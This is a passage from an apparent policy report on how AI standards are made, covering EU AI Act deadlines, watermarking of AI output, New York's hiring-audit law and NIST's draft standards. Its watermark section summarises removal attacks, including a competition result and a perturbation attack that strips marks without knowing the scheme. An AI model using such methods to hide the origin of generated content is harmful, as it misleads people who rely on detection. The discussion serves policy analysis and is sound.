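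This argument is still partly a prediction, since the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. But companies are already designing products and writing internal policies. If 50 providers of hiring tools settle on 50 different tests in the meantime, each will have a reason to lobby for a standard that accepts its own test.

Providers will still make some of these decisions under harmonised standards. In its request, the Commission says that providers should select and declare their accuracy metrics. The main advantage of a standard is that outsiders can see and compare what companies do. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, whereas a company's internal test may never become public.

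The Act has a stronger safeguard for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise, including when neither exists yet, an independent body must do the assessment. Legislators could have extended this rule to hiring and credit-scoring systems, but there were already too few approved bodies for the products that needed them.

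Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute for standards. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow standards. After August 2025 the Commission had a good argument for using this power, but when legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they listed common specifications among the things that were late.

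Common specifications would not have required consensus among national standards bodies, so they would have been a good remedy for a slow procedure. They would have helped less with missing science, since Commission officials have no better test for robustness than the committee does. CADE reports that the Commission was instead drafting guidelines in case the standards were still missing in 2027. The Commission can use guidelines to explain how it reads the law, but following them does not give a company a presumption of conformity, so a cautious company would still need its own evidence and legal advice.

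### Marking AI-generated content without a settled method

Legislators allowed much less delay for another technical duty. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. Legislators gave systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December, while they postponed most high-risk duties by 16 months.

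The science was hardly ready here either. In 2024 NIST listed watermarking and the detection of AI-generated content among the topics that needed more study. Article 50(2) allows for this by requiring the marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.

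Providers have two main ways to mark content. They can attach metadata, a signed record of where a file came from, but this is easily lost because a screenshot does not copy it. They can also put a watermark in the content itself.

In one common method for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured words and compare the total with the half expected by chance. For a text of n words with g favoured ones, the test score is:

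z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose the model picks favoured words 70% of the time, and an editor then replaces half the words, which removes the signal from them.

| Text | Favoured words | Expected by chance | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 100 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |
| 200 words, half replaced | 120 | 100 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 800 words, half replaced | 480 | 400 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

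Editing makes the short text much harder to identify. A university that treated scores of 2.8 or more as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse about 2,300 of every million students who wrote their own 200-word answers. The longer text keeps enough signal to be identified after editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Their detector needed an average of about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) to recognise watermarked text that people had thoroughly paraphrased, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

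Image watermarks usually survive ordinary changes such as compression better than deliberate attacks. In a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS conference, researchers tried to remove invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the pictures. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks.

Watermarking also has a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, considers an attacker who can make small random changes to a marked work and tell whether its quality has suffered. The attacker keeps each change that does no harm and repeats this many times. Eventually the result is close to a random work of the same quality, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked content will not flag it. The attacker does not need to know how the watermark works. The proof depends on assumptions about how easily such changes can be made. The attack may also take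 a lot of computation, so a watermark can still catch people who make no special effort to remove it.

An absolute requirement for robust watermarks would therefore be impossible to meet under these assumptions. The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" avoids that problem, but an authority then has to know what is feasible before it can say that a provider has done too little. Like other robustness requirements, this one needs a list of the changes a mark must survive. For text, it also needs a minimum length and a maximum false alarm rate.

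A code of practice is supposed to supply some of this detail. The first draft, which the Commission published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique was good enough. Providers can use such a code to show what they have done, but the 2026 amendment confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity.

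The amendment does not explain why marking could go ahead without standards when the high-risk duties could not. It says only that providers of existing systems needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. One good reason would be that mistakes in marking are easier to correct. A provider can often replace a weak watermark in a software update, whereas a hospital may have to withdraw a medical product that fails its assessment. Even a poor watermark is useful for identifying some content, as long as people do not assume that unmarked work was made by a person.

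## What firms do and report in audits, interviews and innovation data

Europe has postponed its rules for hiring software until December 2027, but New York City has had a narrower law in force since July 2023. The law shows what employers do when they have to publish a measurement of an AI system, though it cannot directly test NIST's claim about voluntary standards because it is not a consensus standard.

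### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which the auditor works out for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

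impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the result and keep using the tool. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

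The meaning of a ratio of 0.75 also depends on the sample size. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven with 100 of each, but almost never with 1,000 of each.

### What job seekers could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

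| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may use them in a way that the law does not cover, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different legal duties, and no outsider can tell which of them has to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply.

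Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The count may be somewhat low because the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The employers in the sample were also mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates, and companies that recruit warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

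Employers may also be publishing mainly their good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match this count.) Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that mark. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

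An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. A recent amendment to New York State's anti-discrimination law could strengthen this incentive. According to JD Supra, it requires an employer whose practice has a disparate impact to show that the practice is necessary for the business and that no less discriminatory practice would suffice.

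### What the published audits measure

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This looks very different from nine in 386, but much of the gap arises because the two figures count different things. A full audit has up to 23 ratios, with two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Both figures are compatible with most individual ratios looking fine.

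The ratios may be unreliable because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they had it for. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 40%, and the tool selected 36 of the 100 known members of a second group, giving that group an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 25 applicants did not state their race, so the ratio leaves them out.

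- If all 25 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, its selection rate would be 36/125, or 28.8%, and its ratio 0.72.
- If all 25 belonged to it and the tool selected them, the rate would be 61/125, or 48.8%, and the ratio 1.22.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This case is extreme, as they acknowledge, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

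A second weakness affects audits of tools that give each applicant a score. The auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the interview rate is 0.05 for women and 0.15 for men, a ratio of 0.33. Applicants could not learn about this gap from the audit, even though the audit is accurate.

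The choice of data can be a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. If there are too few records, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not measure the tool.

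Auditors interpreted even the definition of the impact ratio differently. Because the denominator is the highest selection rate, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Auditors disagreed mostly about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, the rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which could cause confusion when a small group has a high selection rate. The government institutes that tested a single language model had the same kind of problem, and only found that the method was unclear when they compared results.

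Companies that build auditing tools have met similar problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, list the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered among the difficulties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

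### The city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The state comptroller's office audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

A complaint-based system depends on people knowing they have something to complain about. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's guide to the audit. The comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools and, in a small sample of 12 calls, only three reached the right place.

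The department reviewed 32 companies for compliance and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants most need the department's help in those cases.

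The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The city council has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, but this only orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees and hiring, and does not change what private employers have to do.

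### Weak science or weak rules?

Some of Local Law 144's problems arose because the rule came before the science, but most have other causes.

| Problem | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers publish audits | Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and the city rarely checks | A clearer scope and active enforcement |
| Scores above the median count as success | The rules specify a measure that may not match how employers use the tool | A better specification |
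| Applicants' race or sex is unknown | Incomplete records | Better data collection, and reporting the possible range |
| An employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio | Lawmakers chose disclosure without a limit | A political decision |
| Audits leave out the recruiters and other software around the tool | Limited knowledge of how they affect each other | Research |

The last row is the clearest case for NIST's remedy. A tool can look fair on its own and still contribute to an unfair result if recruiters treat its recommendations differently for different groups. Finding out how often this happens takes research. But visible compliance was not widespread even though the impact ratio requires only simple division and the four-fifths rule is decades older than the law.

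*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a pollution experiment that supports the same point with better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The science of measuring chimney smoke was not in doubt, but auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

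The researchers changed the audit arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Both changes happened without better measuring equipment or a tighter limit.

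In New York's bias audits, as in the old arrangement in Gujarat, the auditor's customer is the company that wants a good result, even though New York's law requires the auditor to be independent. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its criteria, but they found no published audit in which it had failed one. This does not prove that the auditor was dishonest, since the tools may have been good or employers may have kept failures private. The published record is not enough to settle the question.

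Research on bias measurement would still be worthwhile. But a city that waited for perfect measurements would probably get much the same result if it then let employers decide whether to use them and rarely checked.

### Interviews with 23 European organisations

The European evidence is about how organisations are preparing, since nobody has yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. For their March 2025 paper, Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between five and about 4,000 employees. These included the language model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and businesses in healthcare, finance, law, manufacturing and transport.

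The authors describe this range but not how they chose the organisations, so the answers may not represent European AI companies in general. The authors also had a stake in the subject. Robert Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Dominik Ebel worked at CertifAI too, and Linda Jäck worked for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. Companies that develop AI gain from later deadlines, and testing companies gain from clear rules that require tests. These are reasons to be careful with the recommendations, which included a delay of at least a year, though they don't make the interviews false.

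Companies often complained about ambiguity. They did not know, for example, what evidence would satisfy an assessor on bias or robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods for validating the system's performance would be acceptable. This fits NIST's argument fairly well, because researchers and standards bodies had not settled on such methods.

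Other complaints had little to do with science. A legal technology company had to reconcile the Act's requirement to keep logs with professional secrecy laws that differ between countries. A company that sold engineering simulations did not know whether its product would become high-risk if customers used it to control machinery rather than design it. Lawyers and regulators would have to resolve both problems, because more research on robustness would not.

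The expected costs were considerable for small companies:

- AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and 10% to 20% of their founders' or managers' time.
- One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology companies gave figures of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

These were forecasts about standards that had not been finalised. They also cover the full cost of compliance, so they do not show how much more it costs to comply with a vague standard than a clear one. Buying the standards would account for very little of the total. At the usual €100 to €300 each, the roughly 35 planned standards would cost €3,500 to €10,500 altogether, and a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court suggests that companies should be able to read them for free.

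In early 2025 the authors expected companies to have about six to eight months between the publication of the standards and the original deadline of August 2026. The best-known finding is that most interviewees thought this was impractical and said they typically needed 12 months to comply with one standard, even with outside help.

Their example was ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard in use since 2005. Auditors know how to check it and consultants know how to explain it, but companies still need about a year to implement it. A mature standard may spare companies from guessing what a requirement means, but they still have to write procedures, train staff and keep records. A committee that spends longer on the science should not expect companies to make up the time by implementing the standard faster.

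Experience with regulation seemed to matter at least as much as the state of the science. Some established healthcare companies were fairly confident about the AI Act's deadline because they already followed medical device rules. Education companies had no similar experience and found the Act's requirements hard to interpret. Some growing start-ups began preparing in mid-2023, before the standards or even the final law existed. Younger ones put off compliance because they lacked money and clear instructions.

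### What happens after companies adopt a standard

Interviews show what managers expect from a standard but not what effect it has after a company adopts it. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is too new to have a long record, but ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management that is also a process standard, has one.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not.

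This is encouraging for process standards, which some critics dismiss as paperwork. But matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. An ambitious manager may seek a certificate and also run the company well in other ways, and databases do not record ambition. The study also measured business results and workers' welfare. A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to become better organised and sell more software without reducing the harm to people its software is used to assess.

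### Standards and innovation in uncertain markets

The most relevant large study of innovation is *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017), by Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo. They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which regularly asks European companies about their new products and innovation spending. They compared how formal standards and government regulation affected innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a company gets for its money, and asked whether the result depended on how uncertain the market was.

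| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

The authors attribute the pattern to differences in knowledge and influence. In an uncertain market, companies know more than the government about where the technology is going, so a regulator is more likely to require the wrong thing, while a standards committee can draw on the companies' knowledge. In a settled market, the government can catch up, and dominant companies have had time to shape the standards in ways that raise their rivals' costs.

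If standards help most when markets are uncertain, committees should presumably write them early. This need not contradict NIST, because market uncertainty is different from scientific immaturity. Engineers may understand a new type of battery well without knowing whether anyone will buy it. Employers clearly want some kinds of hiring software, even though researchers still disagree about how to test them.

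A direct test of NIST's claim would need a measure of the science behind each standard. In its simplest form, the model would be:

outcome = a + b × adoption + c × maturity + d × (adoption × maturity)

Adoption is 1 if a company follows the standard and 0 if it does not. Maturity is a score for the evidence available when the committee wrote the standard. The effect of adopting the standard is b + d × maturity. NIST's argument implies that d is positive, meaning adoption does more good when the science is stronger. If b is also negative, standards with very weak foundations do harm, which is NIST's "counterproductive" case.

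Blind, Petersen and Riillo estimated something similar, but with market uncertainty in place of maturity, so their result is not evidence for or against doing the science first. Their result is also about innovation, and a standard that keeps a dangerous product off the market might lower innovation efficiency and still be a good standard.

The study gives a useful reason not to treat standards and laws as interchangeable. A voluntary standard that helps companies in an uncertain market might hinder them once a legislature makes it compulsory. The AI Act's harmonised standards are voluntary but carry legal weight, and the German data cannot show where they belong in the table.

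### A proposal for measuring the effects of AI standards

In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, which NIST published in January 2026, the economist Julia Lane (2026) finds little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, and hardly any for emerging technologies such as AI. She proposes a way to get better evidence. The report does not necessarily represent NIST policy.

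Lane would begin by writing down how a standard is supposed to work, from the experts' time and drafting through publication and adoption to the eventual benefits. If a standard later fails, a record of every step would help show whether companies had never heard of it, found it too complicated, or followed it without benefiting.

The hard part is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. Lane uses the example of software that decides whether records in two databases refer to the same person. This matters when agencies combine files on benefits or health, and nobody can do it by hand on a large scale, because two files of a million rows produce a trillion possible pairs. Suppose some agencies adopt a standard for checking such software, and an evaluator records the share of wrong matches:

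| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that adopted the standard | 8% | 5% | −3 points |
| Agencies that did not | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

After adoption, the first group's error rate is three percentage points lower than the second group's, and three points lower than it was before. But the second group's rate also fell by two points, perhaps because all the agencies bought better software. The better estimate of the standard's effect is therefore one point, the difference between the two changes, rather than the three points that either comparison alone would give.

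Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the standard both groups would have improved by the same amount, which is a strong assumption in AI because agencies that adopt a standard early may also be the first to buy better models. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), an earlier draft, gives the example of LEED, a set of standards for green buildings. The companies that helped write LEED and adopted it first were probably different from the rest, so simply comparing how innovative the two groups were would make LEED look more effective than it was.

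An evaluator would need several kinds of data that are now scarce, starting with a record of who adopted a standard and when. The evaluator could use download and sales counts, citations, surveys and companies' published documents. Certificates are better evidence, but they miss companies that follow a standard without paying for certification.

The evaluator also needs measurements from before adoption, which nobody can collect later. Under New York's law, employers did not have to publish impact ratios before July 2023, so there is no earlier public series to compare with the ratios they publish now. An evaluator would also want the same figures from employers in cities without such a law. As Wright and colleagues concluded, researchers cannot tell from the published audits whether discrimination has gone up or down.

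To check whether a standard reduces errors or bias, an evaluator needs a valid way to measure them, which raises many of the same measurement problems that made the standard difficult to write. The best test may also differ between uses such as hiring and farming. If a product follows several standards at once, it may be impossible to separate their effects.

All of this costs money, and Lane recommends a feasibility study before anyone commits to a full evaluation. It can also take a long time. In agricultural research, returns on investment most often took 11 to 20 years to appear. AI changes quickly, so results may appear sooner, but a standard could also be out of date before the evaluation is finished.

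The proposal would test whether a given standard works, and with a modest addition it could also test when to write one. Lane notes that the right comparison may be with a different standard rather than with no standard, so an evaluator could compare an early standard with a later one on the same subject. Experts could rate the evidence behind each standard on the day it is published, which would supply the missing maturity variable without the need to reconstruct it from old documents.

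## Early publication through pilots and provisional documents

A committee that is unsure of the science can publish something weaker than a standard, or try out a draft on real systems before adopting it. Both make sense if mistakes are easy to undo, which depends on whether people treat the text as provisional.

### Documents that commit users to less

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, with different rules for approving and reviewing them.

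| Document | Content | Committee votes needed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only | Simple majority | From time to time, with no fixed end |
| Publicly available specification | Requirements that the market needs urgently | Simple majority | After three years; renewable once, then converted or withdrawn |
| Technical specification | Requirements on a subject that is still developing | Two-thirds | After three years; normally renewed only once |
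| International standard | Requirements or guidance with full consensus | Two-thirds, plus a vote of all members | At least every five years, with no limit on renewals |

A company can't conform to a technical report, because the report contains no requirements. It can conform to a technical specification, and a customer can write one into a contract, but the specification may change or be withdrawn within a few years. In Europe, a technical specification also gives no presumption of conformity, and countries may keep national standards that conflict with it.

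SC 42, the subcommittee on AI, has used these documents for some of its less settled topics. It published a technical report on bias in 2021 and a technical specification on treating bias in 2024. In 2022 it published TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring how well AI systems classify things. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, lists a broader 4213 project that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation.

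### Why process standards come first

SC 42 published its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a full standard in 2023, when its document on measuring classification performance was still a technical specification. A management standard needs no agreed test, applies to every sector and does not go out of date with each new model. Auditors also know how to check one from their work on quality and information security. European committees also finished their management standard, EN 18286, before the standards on accuracy and robustness.

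The main objection is that a company can have good procedures and an unsafe product. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved the quality management system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer was filling implants with industrial silicone. The manufacturer had hidden this from the auditors, who mostly checked procedures and records. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers in this position have no general duty to test the devices or inspect without warning, although they must act on evidence that a device may not comply.

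That was fraud, and a laboratory test of the silicone could have exposed it. With AI, the same gap can occur without dishonesty, because a company can follow its testing procedure and still use a poor test.

Process standards are therefore a reasonable thing to publish early as long as buyers know what the certificate covers.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to speed up the stage before a committee starts work. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals that a standards body can use as a starting point. NIST says it is doing this because companies and others want AI standards quickly, and because many people with relevant expertise don't take part in standards committees.

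The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which to pursue, how broad they should be and what existing work to use. It offered four and chose two, the documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. It set aside the terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content.
2. It publishes an outline of each document. The one on testing came out on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), and a detailed one on documentation followed in September.
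3. It writes a full draft and invites comments by email or at listening sessions that other organisations hold.
4. It revises the draft, more than once if necessary.
5. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the document and SC 42 accepts it, the usual drafts and votes follow.

NIST gives up control at the last step. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), the agency expected to have no more influence over the finished standard than a typical contributor. By the following summer, it expected to "contribute heavily" but still to be one of many contributors.

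NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). At the end of July the text on testing was still an outline, and no draft is known to have been submitted to a standards body. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the official who leads the work, leaves open whether the process will speed up standards.

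A rough calculation shows how hard that will be. Suppose NIST hands over the documentation draft in January 2027, 22 months after it announced the project. If SC 42 had started on its own in March 2025 and taken 36 months, the slow end of the usual range, it would have finished in March 2028. To finish sooner using NIST's draft, it would need to take less than 14 months from the handover, and ISO's three fixed-length ballots take up eight of those. If SC 42 had needed only 24 months on its own, it would have finished in March 2027, two months after the handover, so the zero draft could not save any time. The draft could still lead to a better standard by bringing in people who would never have joined a committee, or to a standard that nobody would otherwise have proposed.

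### What the zero drafts leave out

The project still follows NIST's principle of putting the science first. It covers only topics with "a science-backed body of work", and NIST has narrowed both documents where it thought such work was lacking.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing a dataset or a model. The draft follows ISO's conventions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company that claims its documentation conforms must have met every "shall", but the claim is voluntary.

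The templates cover models and datasets but not whole AI systems. A chatbot, for example, may consist of a language model, a search tool and a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Its developer could describe the model fully without mentioning the filter. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that too little has been written about documenting whole systems to base a standard on, and that they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others.

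The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to commit to addressing the subject in future work, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The criticism of the draft's coverage is fair, but it is also consistent with NIST's judgement, because competing frameworks can exist before anyone knows which works. A technical report comparing them would be a sensible first step.

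NIST kept testing as a topic but treated it more abstractly. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework for planning tests and does not recommend specific methods, because the field is changing too fast. Its most useful part is probably the vocabulary, which includes the distinction between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. A transcription tool might meet a specification of 95% accuracy on clear recordings and still be useless in a noisy emergency room. A tester who says they "evaluated" the tool could mean either verification or validation.

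This document would probably be easy to agree on and slow to go out of date, but it would let two testers choose different tests, as the European draft on robustness does.

### Standards for AI agents

Agents are the hardest current case for NIST's approach, because companies are already using them and no consensus standards exist. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) describes NIST's three-part initiative on agents. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. They support protocols that software communities develop in the open. They also research security and how agents prove their identity.

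Work on agent identity, for example, is still at an early stage. If an employee asks an agent to book a trip, and that agent passes the hotel booking to another company's agent, the hotel needs to know whom the second agent is acting for and how much it may spend. NIST published a concept paper on such problems in February 2026 and received more than 600 emails in response. Respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols and to cover agents that pass tasks to each other or work across several organisations. NIST's next steps were to summarise the comments and write a project description. The final product will be a practice guide with example designs rather than a standard.

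At a conference in May 2026, Dunietz said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate older, predictive systems, which most organisations still use. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) also quotes Stevie Bergman of CAISI, who said NIST could learn from pilots and evaluations in particular sectors and then publish papers and guidelines for everyone else.

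Terminology has moved faster. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents, and said the classification should inform later standards. The title uses "SI" instead of "AI" because President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use "super intelligence", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). A common vocabulary is worth publishing early, although it may be revised for reasons other than better science, as this change of name shows.

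### Three years of drafting at the current rate of progress

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report on insuring AI agents, compares how four documents deal with hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up. The comparison illustrates the choice between revising a document often and wording it vaguely.

| Document | Treatment of hallucinations | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Does not mention them; the company defines and documents its own checks | Probably every five years |
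| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its profile for generative AI | Names the risk and recommends safeguards | Every few years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Has a general control for invalid outputs | Unknown |
| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Requires particular safeguards and a pass in outside tests | Quarterly |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. AIUC-1 can change quickly partly because it is a single company's product and does not need the consensus that a formal standard requires.

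The report says that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If that continues, the growth between two versions of a document depends on the time between them as follows:

growth = 2^(months between versions / 4)

| Time between versions | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 3 years | 9 | 512 times |
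| 5 years | 15 | about 33,000 times |

Suppose a committee starts work on a standard when agents can complete tasks that take a person one hour. To be safe, it requires tests on tasks of up to four hours. Agents reach that limit after eight months. By the time the committee publishes the standard, three years after starting, agents can complete tasks of 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks, and the longest task in the required tests is less than 1% of that length.

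The trend may not last, and the danger an agent poses does not grow in proportion to how long it can work. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If task length doubled every seven months, a slower rate that the research group METR measured for 2019 to 2025, agents would complete tasks of about 35 hours after three years, almost nine times as long as the longest test.

The committee could instead require tests on tasks as long as the longest ones the company sells the agent for. This would give an auditor something definite to check, and the requirement would adjust as agents improve. But somebody would still have to invent and mark a test that lasts 13 weeks.

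Frequent revision also makes compliance harder. AIUC-1's schedule allows 12 versions in three years. European companies told Kilian and colleagues that they typically need a year to comply with one standard. At AIUC-1's pace, three or four newer versions would be out by then. Companies could manage small changes, but they could not rebuild their testing every quarter.

One compromise is to split a standard into separate documents, so that the parts that go out of date quickly are apart from those that last. NIST suggested this for its documentation draft, with one standard for the basic templates and a second for detailed guidance on filling them in, as ISO has done for information security. The committee could then revise the guidance without reopening the templates. A general document can last for years without a new version. NIST released version 1.0 of its own framework in January 2023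 and a draft of version 2.0 in December 2026 (NIST, 2026).

### Singapore's trial on working products

A pilot can reveal problems that a committee would not find by reading its own draft. In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a body that the authority set up, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI in real products with 16 specialist testing companies. One of the products was a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. The organisers published the results in May 2025, and four findings stood out:

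- The risks that mattered depended on the product, so testers had to spend time working out what to test. A general safety benchmark would not reveal whether a medical summary left out an important detail.
- Hardly anyone had suitable test data. Testers had to create realistic, unusual and hostile examples, often with the help of AI.
- Checking only the final answer was often not enough. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, testers need to know whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one.
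- Language models were useful as judges, but only if people designed the marking carefully and checked it.

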